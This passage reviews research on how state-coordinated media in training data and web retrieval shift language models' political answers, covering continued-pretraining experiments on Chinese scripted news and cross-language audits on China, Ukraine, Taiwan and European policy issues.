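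This is good evidence that the companies' training data contain Chinese state text or copies of it, but weaker evidence that the text affects political answers. In another test with longer passages, four of the five models completed a report of Xi Jinping's condolences to Vladimir Putin after a fire on an airliner in Moscow. A model can reproduce a condolence message without becoming more favourable to the Chinese government, and much of the wording is standard in such messages.

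### Training a model on scripted news

Waight and colleagues tested whether Chinese state media changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a downloadable model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese, so it probably contained almost no Chinese state media.

The researchers trained three copies of the model on different Chinese texts. The first was trained on scripted news, which newspapers had printed on the central government's instructions. The second was trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. The third was trained on CulturaX documents of similar length that shared little or no wording with state-coordinated media. If Chinese news in general made the model more favourable to the government, the scripted and unscripted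 articles would have about the same effect.

The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example contained at most 512 tokens, so the first saved version had trained on no more than 3.3 million new tokens. They used LoRA, which saves computing power by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. They then gave every saved version the same brief post-training on 6,706 mostly English instructions so that it could answer questions.

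Each version answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original Llama 2's answer and chose the one more favourable to China. The original Llama 2 had received only the post-training. A version's win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o chose its answer, so 50% would mean no change.

After the first 6,400 examples of scripted news, the win rate was almost 80%. The margin of error for 144 questions is about 7 percentage points, so chance can't explain the result. The other two sets of documents also raised the win rate, but by less. The study's web page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, shows the results for all three sets at every stage.

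A win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much, so a version that added one mild compliment to 115 of its 144 answers could also score 80%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again had the largest effect. They published some of the answers, and the table summarises two sets of them.

| Added text | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
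|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, under the Communist Party | Yes, voting is free and the system is multi-party |
| Unscripted news | No, its system is a hybrid | Yes, but many rules are unfair and candidates need government approval |
| Scripted news | No, it is a socialist democracy | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct severely |

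The answers in these examples differ in substance, but not all in the same direction. The copy trained on unscripted news gave the most critical account of elections. The copy trained on general web text wrongly described the elections as multi-party, so a model can give a flattering answer without having trained on state media.

Scripted news had a similar effect when the researchers trained fewer parameters, and when they repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer and smaller model.

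The size of the effect in commercial models is harder to estimate. All the new text the scripted copy trained on came from the state, whereas 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX match state wording. The copy also trained on this text last, and later examples tend to influence a model more because training partly overwrites what it learned earlier. Both differences make the effect larger in the experiment than one would expect in practice. But the experiment could also understate the effect, because a commercial model may train on millions of documents with state wording rather than tens of thousands, and the experiment left out the effects of censorship on other text. Waight and colleagues say the result shows a plausible mechanism, but they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

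The comparison between scripted and unscripted news is also imperfect because articles were matched on topics as broad as "local politics". The scripted articles may have covered the party's achievements more than the unscripted ones did.

### Spillover into other languages

The researchers also asked the copy of the model trained on scripted news the questions about China in seven other languages or scripts. The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles, followed by traditional Chinese and Japanese, then Korean. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less. English answers also became somewhat more favourable.

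This order roughly follows how many tokens each language shares with simplified Chinese. A model stores one set of numbers for each token and uses it in every language. Training on Chinese articles can change the numbers for a character that Japanese also uses, and so change the model's answers in Japanese. Shared tokens may not be the only reason, because Japanese and Korean text is also closer to Chinese text in vocabulary and subject matter than Spanish text is.

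Mainland newspapers are printed in simplified characters, but they could still affect the answers that people in Taiwan and Hong Kong receive in traditional characters, even if local media publish very different views. An audit that looked only at text in traditional characters would miss this influence.

Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China, so the scripted articles did not just make the model more positive about governments in general.

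### Five languages with nearly the same opinions

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found much weaker differences between languages. They tested 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian by having them agree or disagree with 239 statements. The statements came from European voting advice applications, which are websites that help voters compare their views with those of parties.

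The researchers varied the wording of the questions and asked each version 30 times. Nine models failed at least half of the consistency tests, so the comparison between languages covers only the other six, including GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the six leaned left, and they differed from one another far more than any of them differed between languages.

Overall, none of the four other languages produced answers that differed significantly from the English ones on the left-right scale, but German, Spanish and Italian answers were more favourable to environmental protection. Only three models individually showed significant differences between languages, on environmental protection and the welfare state. The models did not reproduce the considerable differences in average political position that surveys show between European countries.

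Similar answers across languages could mean that a model applies the same opinions in every language, or that it learned separate opinions from, for example, German and Italian text, and these happen to agree. To distinguish these possibilities, Weeber and colleagues changed the opinions of two models, Phi 3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using only English text. If a model's opinions were separate for each language, only its English answers should change.

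They used preference training, in which a model sees two possible answers and learns to make one of them more probable. The answers agreed or disagreed with statements from English-language party manifestos, 5,000 from the left and 5,000 from the right. To make a left-leaning version, they trained the model to agree with the left's statements and disagree with the right's. They did the reverse for a right-leaning version.

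Both models moved in the intended direction in all five languages. After training, Phi's answers did not differ significantly between languages. Llama's answers differed significantly on the welfare state after training towards the right, but stayed similar across languages on most other issues. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left because the models already leaned left before training.

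### English as an internal pivot

One explanation is that a model processes other languages through English as an internal pivot. Waight's and Weeber's teams both cite *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a 2024 paper by Wendler and colleagues, as evidence that models represent concepts in a form closer to English than to other languages. If so, a model may answer a German question about rent control largely from its English training text, and changing the opinions it expresses in English would also change those it expresses in German.

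Weeber and colleagues suggest that all languages in a model may instead be closely linked, so that training in any of them would affect the rest. They trained only in English, so their results fit both explanations. Preference training in Italian would help to distinguish the two. English would have a special role if this training changed Italian answers but not English ones. If it changed answers in all five languages equally, training in any language would affect the others.

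If English text dominates a model's answers in every language, corpus builders who balance the views in the Italian text better may hardly change the Italian answers. But if text in any language can influence answers in the others, state media in one large language could affect answers in many others.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments covered different topics. One of the European statements is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. People argue for and against such policies in all five languages, often in similar terms, so a model could learn much the same range of opinions from each. Chinese text about the Communist Party, by contrast, comes disproportionately from the party itself, while much English text about the party comes from people free to criticise it.

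This would explain why Weeber's team found few differences before they changed the models, but not why training in English then shifted the opinions expressed in the other four languages. If the opinions in each language were separate and merely similar, training in English would not have changed the others.

Shared tokens could explain that result. English, German, French, Spanish and Italian use the same alphabet and share many parts of words, while English and Chinese share very few. But Weeber and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Neplenbroek and colleagues, who trained models in English to avoid social stereotypes. The training also worked in other languages, with no systematic difference between Western and non-Western ones, so shared tokens can be only part of the explanation.

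The two teams also trained their models differently. Preference training rewarded agreeing or disagreeing with statements, in the same format as the later test. A model could have learned a general habit of siding with the left or the right, which it could apply in any language. Continued pretraining on Chinese articles mostly taught the model which Chinese words follow others. When Weeber's team had the preference-trained models write summaries of political issues, the right-trained versions became less left-leaning, but most still leaned left. The training therefore affected more than the models' agree-or-disagree answers, but its effect on the summaries was weaker.

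The measurements also differ in sensitivity. If a model gives the same verdict in two languages but adds a friendly sentence about the government in one, an LLM judge comparing the answers could pick the friendlier one every time, for a win rate of 100%. A test that records only agreement or disagreement would show no difference. The European study could also have missed real differences on some issues, since only 16 of its statements concern restrictions on migration.

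Serbian would allow a cleaner test of the role of tokens, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A researcher could train a model on Serbian state news in Cyrillic and then ask it the same questions in each script. The language, the topic and the state would stay the same. If the training changed the answers much more in Cyrillic than in Latin, shared tokens would be the likely reason.

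When a language has little training text, Weeber and colleagues expect a model to answer in it much as it does in English. But Waight and colleagues expect state influence to be strongest in such languages, if the language is mostly confined to one country and the state publishes a lot of text in consistent wording.

Both predictions could be right for different questions. If a model's training data contains very little Turkmen text about carbon taxes, the model may answer a Turkmen question about them using what it learned from English. Asked in Turkmen about Turkmenistan's president, it may draw on state media, which supply much of the available Turkmen text. A test of general opinions could then find no difference between answers in Turkmen and English, even if answers about Turkmenistan's government differed greatly. Neither team has tested this by training a model on text in a small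 language.

### Comparing stances in a corpus and a model

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the stances in training data with those of the resulting models. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because the three models' training data are public and don't overlap. They excluded Apertus because it shares two large datasets with OLMo 3.

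The researchers drew random samples from each model's pretraining data, leaving out collections of code and mathematics, and removed non-English documents. Between 4.5% and 6.2% of the remaining documents leaned left or right. Every dataset had between 1.7 and 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

They then measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration, the welfare state, and law and order. For each issue, they used a language model to label documents as supporting or opposing a position and calculated

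stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

If 60 documents support more environmental protection and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used the same 239 statements as Weeber's team. They presented each statement in 72 combinations of wording and instructions and collected 30 answers to each combination. The models' stances correlated with those of the data at 0.88 across the eight issues.

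A correlation this high across eight issues is unlikely to be due to chance, but eight points are too few to measure it precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval, which assumes that the issues are independent, runs from about 0.46 to 0.98.

A high correlation between the stances in the data and those of the models may reflect only a shared left-wing lean. The researchers class support for four of the positions as left-wing and support for the other four as right-wing. If both the data and the models lean left, their stances will tend to be positive on the left-wing positions and negative on the right-wing ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation. For example, if the average stance in both is 0.4 on the left-wing positions and −0.4 on the right-wing ones, and individual issues vary around these averages by about 0.15, independently in the data and the models, the correlation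 will be about 0.88. The data would then predict that a model leans left, but not which left-wing position it supports most.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model reproduces the proportions in its training text. If a model's stance were exactly half as strong as its data's on every issue, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation doesn't show which corpus is responsible either, because Ceron and colleagues found very similar stances in all the pretraining datasets. OLMo's stances might correlate just as well with Pythia's data, which it never trained on.

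The result is consistent with Waight's experiment, which shows that changing the text can change answers. But the result covers mostly English models and only English documents. A correlation between English text and answers doesn't establish that Polish text has the same effect on Polish answers, especially if models use English as a pivot. Researchers could repeat the analysis on Apertus by measuring the stances in its training text in each language and comparing them with its answers in that language. Twenty languages and eight issues would give 160 pairs, though the pairs would not be fully independent because some languages and issues are related.

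### What post-training adds

OLMo 3's post-training data contain fewer political documents than its pretraining data, but those documents lean further left. Its main pretraining dataset has 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio is 6.3 in the example answers it trained on and 4.5 in the examples for preference training.

Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation between the training data and the models' stances in most of the base models, which had not yet had any post-training. These stances therefore existed before post-training, although post-training may have strengthened them. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than base models. They suspected that the people who wrote the training examples were younger, better educated and more liberal than the general population.

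Deliberate post-training can have a much larger effect. Weeber's team used it to move models to the left and to the right, training each version on 20,000 political examples that all favoured one side. In OLMo's preference data, only about 5,100 of the 224,000 documents have a political leaning, and nobody selected them to change the model's opinions. Outsiders can't tell which of the two commercial post-training resembles more.

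The language of post-training also affects a model's answers. When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training instructions for their copies of Llama 2 into Chinese, scripted news had a smaller effect on the Chinese answers. Post-training in a language may therefore mask part of what a model learned from that language's text. In the many languages that Apertus's post-training did not cover, any such masking would have to transfer from another language.

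### Retrieval as a second route

Assistants that search the web can draw on state media even if they were not trained on it. Researchers study this route using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval with BorderLines, a set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories from *This Land is {Your, My} Land*. It asks about each territory in English and the languages of the countries that claim it. For every question, a model must choose the country to which the territory belongs. Three scores summarise the answers:

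- *Agreement with Wikipedia* is the share of English answers that match the country named in Wikipedia. The researchers use it as a measure of factual accuracy.
- *Consistency* is the share of pairs of languages in which the model gives the same answer. If it names Russia in Russian but Ukraine in Ukrainian and English, one pair out of three agrees, and the score is 33%.
- *Geopolitical bias* is (C − N)/N. C is the rate of agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory, and N is the rate in the other claimants' languages.

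If answers match Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling countries' languages and 40% in the others, the bias score is 100%. The model would be twice as likely to give Wikipedia's answer to people in the country that controls the territory.

The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, articles from the WorldStateMedia dataset. They varied whether the articles were in English or the outlets' own languages, and which outlets' articles a model could receive. In some runs, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets' articles. In others, it could retrieve articles from the state media of every country that claimed the disputed territory.

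Pooling all the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent and less biased, whether or not the articles were in English, probably because asking the same question in two languages then retrieves many of the same articles. But pooling also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, especially with articles in the outlets' own languages. Retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of the 16 combinations of model, article language and pool, made no difference in six and raised it in two.

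Retrieving Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in seven of eight cases. This comparison favours Wikipedia, because it supplied both the documents and the reference answers. A lower score after retrieving state media means that a model's answers moved away from Wikipedia's, which in a sovereignty dispute doesn't always make them less accurate.

A system's answers can be consistent across languages and still favour whichever side publishes most. Of the English articles that the researchers compared from Russian and Ukrainian state-controlled outlets, about 98% were Russian. If a system drew five of them at random, all five would be Russian about 90% of the time. Retrieval programs choose documents by similarity to the question rather than at random, but they would still have few Ukrainian articles to choose from. People asking in Russian, Ukrainian and English might then receive the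 same answer, based mostly on Russian sources. A system could avoid this by retrieving an equal number of articles from each claimant.

Answers diverged most when a model received only one country's English-language state media. With these articles, the bias scores of Llama and Command-R, another of the four models, exceeded 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that articles written for foreigners may be more polarising, and that models may adopt claims more readily when they read them in English. They did not measure the two effects separately. Translating the same articles between English and the outlet's own language could separate them, because it would change the language but keep the content.

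All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh conflicting sources better. Retrieval also draws on different text than training does. An assistant with web search might find reporting by outlets that have opted out only of AI training, such as CamboJA News, even if none of that reporting was in its training corpus. This depends on whether the search service treats answering a question as search rather than as training.

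## Comparing a model's answers across languages

Outsiders can ask a commercial model the same question in two languages, even though they can't retrain it. If the answers favor different viewpoints, one possible reason is that the training texts in those languages differ. Researchers have made such comparisons in more than a hundred languages, mostly on questions about China and the war in Ukraine.

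### How a paired comparison works

Researchers write a list of questions, translate them, and put each one to the model in both languages. A judge, either a person or another language model, then picks the answer that is more favourable to one side, such as the Chinese government. In this example, the win rate is the share of questions for which the judge picked the answer to the Chinese prompt. A win rate of 50% means there is no language gap.

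A judge who saw one answer in Chinese and the other in English would know which prompt produced each answer. Waight and colleagues therefore translated every answer into the other language, so judges could compare each pair once entirely in English and once entirely in Chinese.

Averaging the two comparisons also cancels some of the effects of translation. Suppose judges would choose the Chinese-prompted answer 70% of the time if translation had no effect, but they choose translated text 5 points less often because it sounds less warm. The Chinese-prompted answer then wins 65% of the time in English, where it is the translation, and 75% in Chinese, where the other answer is the translation, so the average is still 70%.

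In other audits, researchers ask the model in each language how strongly it agrees with a statement, then subtract one language's average score from another's. Unlike a win rate, this difference shows how large the gap is. Neither method shows which answer is closer to the truth.

### Chinese and English answers about China

An early study, *Red AI?* (Zhou and Zhang, 2023), compared GPT-3.5's answers in English and Simplified Chinese to 533 political questions about China and the United States, with 184 science questions as a benchmark. The English and Chinese answers agreed in content for 85% of the science questions, 83% of the questions about the United States and 73% of those about China.

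In 58 of the 73 inconsistent pairs about China, the Chinese answer portrayed the country more favorably. One question was whether children with rural household registration can attend urban public schools. The model answered yes in Chinese, but in English it described rules that exclude them.

Zhou and Zhang also rated the tone of each answer from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Answers about China averaged −0.16 in Chinese and −0.56 in English, while answers about the United States averaged practically the same in both languages (−0.32 in Chinese and −0.33 in English). Zhou and Zhang concluded that the model was tolerant of the country associated with the prompt language and strict with the other, but their averages support this only for China.

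In a preregistered test, Waight and colleagues collected GPT-3.5's answers in November 2023 to 70 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and to 191 questions that were not about China. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers, each with one answer prompted in Chinese. For the questions about China, an average of 75.3% of the assistants chose the Chinese-prompted answer as more favourable to China. For the other questions the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from guessing, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more complimentary about everything in Chinese.

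Language models then judged four commercial models' answers to 828 questions about six countries. The table shows the results for China.

| Model | Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Results for English-speaking countries showed no clear pattern. For Russia and North Korea, the judges preferred the Chinese-prompted answer between 53.5% and 77.8% of the time, depending on the model and country. This may be because Chinese media describe these two governments more favorably than English-language media do.

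GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Claude 3 Opus judged the Anthropic ones, so each also judged its own answers. To check for errors, the researchers had three assistants label a sample of the pairs and used the majority labels to correct the estimates. The corrected results were much the same.

Questions written by researchers may differ from what people ask, so Waight and colleagues examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Half of the political requests in their Chinese-language sample were for text such as school essays and work documents. Another 30% were for information or opinions, and 18% were for help with editing, translating or summarising.

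A repeat of the comparison used 822 WildChat prompts and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. This is good evidence that real users encounter the gap when they ask about these subjects, but it doesn't show how often they ask.

Chatbots can also repeat false claims more often in one language than in another. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Given ten false claims that favour China, the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the sources and systems that the chatbots rely on in each language, so some of it may come from web search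 rather than training. Ten claims are too few to estimate how often chatbots repeat Chinese propaganda in general.

### The gap in newer models

The four models that Waight and colleagues tested in both Chinese and English date from 2024 or earlier. *Model Audit*, on the study's website, repeats the 828 questions with nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six language models from five developers judged the answers, so the result depends less on any one judge.

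Solomon Messing (2026), a co-author who built the website, writes that newer models tend to be even more positive about China when answering in Chinese. They also complete distinctive phrases from Chinese state media at much higher rates than older models. The two changes are consistent with each other, but larger models memorise more text of every kind, so better recall of state phrases may not be why the answers became more favourable.

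The old and new percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed how they treat refusals. The original study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, and they usually lost. The new audit excludes every question the model refused in either language. This matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 23.8% and 22.5% of the prompts.

Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions only when asked in Chinese, and its Chinese answer wins on 60 of the other 80. Its Chinese win rate is 75% if refusals are left out and 60% if they count as losses. The size of the measured gap between languages therefore depends on how refusals are counted.

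A small gap between languages doesn't mean that a model is neutral. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons, because the English answers were already very favourable. The English answers called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy", which is the Chinese Communist Party's own term.

To detect this, *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each combination of a model and a language is a player with a strength, and the probability that player A's answer is more favourable than player B's is

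a / (a + b),

where a and b are their strengths. The audit puts DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds at about 40 times those of the average model. Against an average opponent with a strength of 1, it would therefore give the more pro-China answer 40/41, or 98%, of the time. Waight and colleagues had found much the same for an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, whose answers were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of their prompts.

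### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries whose governments control the press. Waight and colleagues tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. They compared the gaps with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

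The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models were about equally favourable in both languages. The GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language. The researchers point to earlier findings that competition between news outlets can increase the demand for negative news.

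The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Questions about the United States and China did not produce the same pattern, although answers about foreign governments would also have been kinder if models' answers were just more polite in some languages. The original pattern remained when the researchers compared the national languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and when they used other measures of press freedom.

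*Cross-National Audit* repeats the test with newer models. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how much the answers in its national language favour the government. The correlation covers 38 countries, apparently the original 37 plus China, which the new audit shows for reference. Press freedom therefore accounts for about four fifths of the variation between countries (r² = 0.79). These results use averages over many questions, and individual answers vary much more.

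The 70% rule leaves out Russian, Arabic and Spanish, in which several governments publish a great deal. The correlation also can't separate press freedom from factors that vary with it, such as the amount of independent text.

Public health agencies, like state media, may influence answers in this way, especially where one country has most of a language's speakers. Waight and colleagues found signs of this in a smaller study of vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries.

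### One language in two scripts

Chinese and English text differ in grammar, vocabulary and many other ways, as well as in politics. Ahmed and colleagues avoided most of these differences by writing the same Chinese prompts in both the Simplified characters used in mainland China and the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The wording and grammar are the same in both versions, but the model receives different character codes.

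The researchers tested seven models between November 2024 and January 2025: two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and Meta's Llama 3.2. Every prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a subject. The subjects were 582 keywords that Chinese platforms censor, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects. As a control, they used 491 random nouns with no political meaning. They gave each prompt to each model ten times.

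In one comparison, ChatGPT was asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. When asked in Simplified characters, it described their festivals and farming and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, camps and genocide.

Ahmed and colleagues used four measures of what they call censorship bias:

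- *Refusals:* whether the model refused significantly more often in one script than in the other.
- *Opinion:* whether a program that rates positive and negative sentiment found the Simplified answers more neutral.
- *Similarity to censored text:* whether their classifier labelled more of the Simplified answers as censored. They had trained it to distinguish Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia. Its 91% accuracy in a test on news articles combines 93% for Chinese state media and 87% for the *New York Times*.
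- *Word associations:* whether subjects had weaker links to positive and negative adjectives in word embeddings trained on the Simplified answers.

The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant result on each measure. For the last column, the researchers asked the questions in English and told each model to answer in one of the two scripts.

| Measure | Sensitive subjects, Chinese prompts | Random nouns, Chinese prompts | Sensitive subjects, English prompts |
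|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Opinion | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Similarity to censored text | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Word associations | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that every model shows evidence of censorship bias. With Chinese prompts, 17 of the 28 results for sensitive subjects are significant. But in six of those 17, the same model also differed significantly between scripts on random nouns, which Chinese censors have no reason to suppress. Excluding these six leaves 11, none of them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.2. This test is strict because it excludes a result even when the difference on sensitive subjects is large and the difference on nouns is small but significant.

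The refusals are weak evidence of censorship, because the researchers counted differences between the two scripts in either direction. In total, the models refused 9,835 prompts in Traditional characters and 7,850 in Simplified ones. Many refusals concerned sexual keywords, which developers have other reasons to block. Surprisingly, the classifier labelled a substantial share of the two Claude models' Traditional answers as censored, but almost none of their Simplified ones.

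The best evidence is that all the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more positive about pro-government subjects in Simplified Chinese characters and more positive about dissidents in Traditional ones. One would expect this pattern if the Simplified training text had been censored.

Asking in English cut the number of refusals from 17,685 to 8,741 and removed the difference in word associations. But 15 of the 28 results were still significant, and the number of models with a difference in opinion rose from four to six. The language a model answers in therefore seems to matter as well as the language of the question.

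### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is the broadest audit of current models. In September 2026, Chupilkin had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Ten statements expressed a Russian position, and each was paired with a matching Ukrainian one. In one pair, for example, the Russian statement blamed the war on NATO's expansion and the Ukrainian statement blamed it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated every statement ten times in each language, which gave 67,200 scores in total.

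For each language, Chupilkin calculated

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones.

If a model rates the Russian statements 15 on average and the Ukrainian ones 85, its balance is −70. A balance of zero means it agrees equally with both sides.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
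| Mandarin Chinese (Simplified) | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but much more in some than others. The 25.5-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian is mostly due to the Ukrainian answers. When Chupilkin averaged the scores of each country's official languages, the mean across countries was −47.92. The Russian score is 3 points from this mean, while the Ukrainian score is almost 23 points from it. Mandarin answers leaned slightly less towards Ukraine than Russian ones did, which also suggests that Russian is a fairly ordinary language for questions about the war.

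Chupilkin compared the country scores with three independent measures of attitudes to the war:

- *Public opinion.* In 35 countries polled by the Pew Research Center in 2024, the correlation between the balance and favourable views of Russia was 0.57.
- *Diplomacy.* Across 183 countries, the correlation with withholding support from six United Nations resolutions on the war was 0.38.
- *Aid.* Among 41 donors, the correlation with aid to Ukraine as a share of the economy was −0.71.

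The squares of these correlations are about 0.32, 0.15 and 0.50, so a language's score predicts its countries' aid to Ukraine moderately well but their votes poorly. The correlations ran in the same directions for all three models, and leaving out any one pair of statements hardly changed the order of the countries.

The correlations are less precise than Chupilkin's published ranges suggest. His 95% interval for the correlation with public opinion runs from 0.44 to 0.62, but it accounts only for chance in the choice of statements and in the models' answers. If the 35 countries are treated as a sample, the usual 95% interval is about 0.29 to 0.76.

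Countries that share a language also don't provide independent evidence, but all three correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin averaged countries with identical sets of languages.

Some country scores depend heavily on a single small language. The Central African Republic, where Russian military personnel have supported the army, had the most Russia-leaning score of any country, at −38.25. Chupilkin gives equal weight to its two official languages, Sango and French, which implies a score of about −49 for French. That is close to the average, so the country's position comes from Sango alone. Sango has very little web text, and a model that understands it poorly may give less decisive answers, which would also move the score towards zero.

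The statements, which Chupilkin chose himself, could also affect the results. He did not register his plan in advance, and he relied on automatic checks of the translations. He did not examine any training text, and he presents the spread of wartime propaganda through such text only as a possible explanation.

### When the answer changes sides

Chupilkin's models varied by language in how strongly they supported Ukraine, but they did not switch sides. On other disputes, a model can switch sides when the language changes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) questioned nine models about 24 political issues. For seven disputes between speakers of different languages, they asked seven of the models three versions of the question in each language and took the majority answer.

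The models' answers changed sides between the two languages in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). They tended to favor the side whose language the prompt used. For example, GPT-4o-mini's answers favored Greece's position on the Aegean islands when the prompt was in Greek and Turkey's when it was in Turkish.

Translating the original English question changed the models' positions in 30 of 126 cases (24%), while a short argument for the opposite side changed them in 27 of 168 (16%). The comparison slightly favours translation, because a dispute with two languages counted as a change if the answer differed in either one.

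The war in Ukraine was an exception. All seven models backed Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian, which agrees with Chupilkin's results. At least six of them also assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages, unlike GPT-4 in the 2023 test. The models may be more consistent on Ukraine because its side is prominent in English and other widely spoken languages, whereas fewer people outside Greece and Turkey write about the Aegean islands.

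Another way to compare a model's answers across languages is to ask for numbers, which can be compared without judging tone. Chupilkin cites a 2025 study by Steinert and Kazenwadel that compared ChatGPT's estimates of conflict deaths when asked in Arabic and Hebrew, and in Turkish and Kurdish. If the model estimated 40 deaths in one language and 60 in the other for the same event, the answers would be inconsistent regardless of one's view of the conflict.

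A model can also favour a government by refusing to answer questions. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Urman and Makhortykh compared chatbots' answers to questions about the Russian government in Russian, Ukrainian and English. They found that Google's chatbot in particular followed known Russian information controls more closely when asked in Russian. It was also prone to false statements about Vladimir Putin's opponents. An audit that discards refusals, as the newer version of Waight's does, would miss the closer match with Russian information controls.

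### Taiwan's status

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) gave 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English, such as whether it is a country and who governs it. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and contained none of the listed phrases associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring reflects a Taiwanese position. An answer that accurately explained Beijing's "One China principle" could fail just for using the phrase.

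Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but the published scores show a difference in only 12. The other five gave consistent results on all ten questions. Adding up the scores by the models' country of origin gives the following pass rates.

| Models | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| Ten American models | 81% | 88% |
| Six Chinese models | 25% | 17% |
| One French model | 40% | 30% |

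A model's country of origin mattered far more than the language of the question. The American models did slightly worse in Chinese, as Waight's results suggest they would, and the Chinese models did slightly worse in English. Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have trained their models to promote Beijing's views to foreigners. But only three of the six Chinese models did worse in English, and most of the difference comes from DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English.

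DeepSeek Chat's gap is also the only one that Ko finds statistically significant. The model passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and it failed none in Chinese that it passed in English. Ko's test gives a probability of 4.6% for a difference this large, but the test is an approximation that works badly with so few questions. If each of the four questions had been equally likely to favor either language, all four would have favored the same one 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴). Ten questions are too few to establish a language gap for any of these models.

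### Where the audits agree and disagree

The most consistent finding is that models usually answer questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The gap between languages also varied by topic across the audits. It nearly disappeared on Waight's control questions, and Weeber and colleagues found little difference among five European languages on ordinary policy questions.

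The evidence on broad ideology is less consistent. In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) used statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz that places people on an economic and a social scale. A DeepSeek model's agreement with the statements varied noticeably across 33 languages. This result may differ from Weeber's because many of the 33 languages are less closely related than Weeber's five, but the two studies also tested different models and statements.

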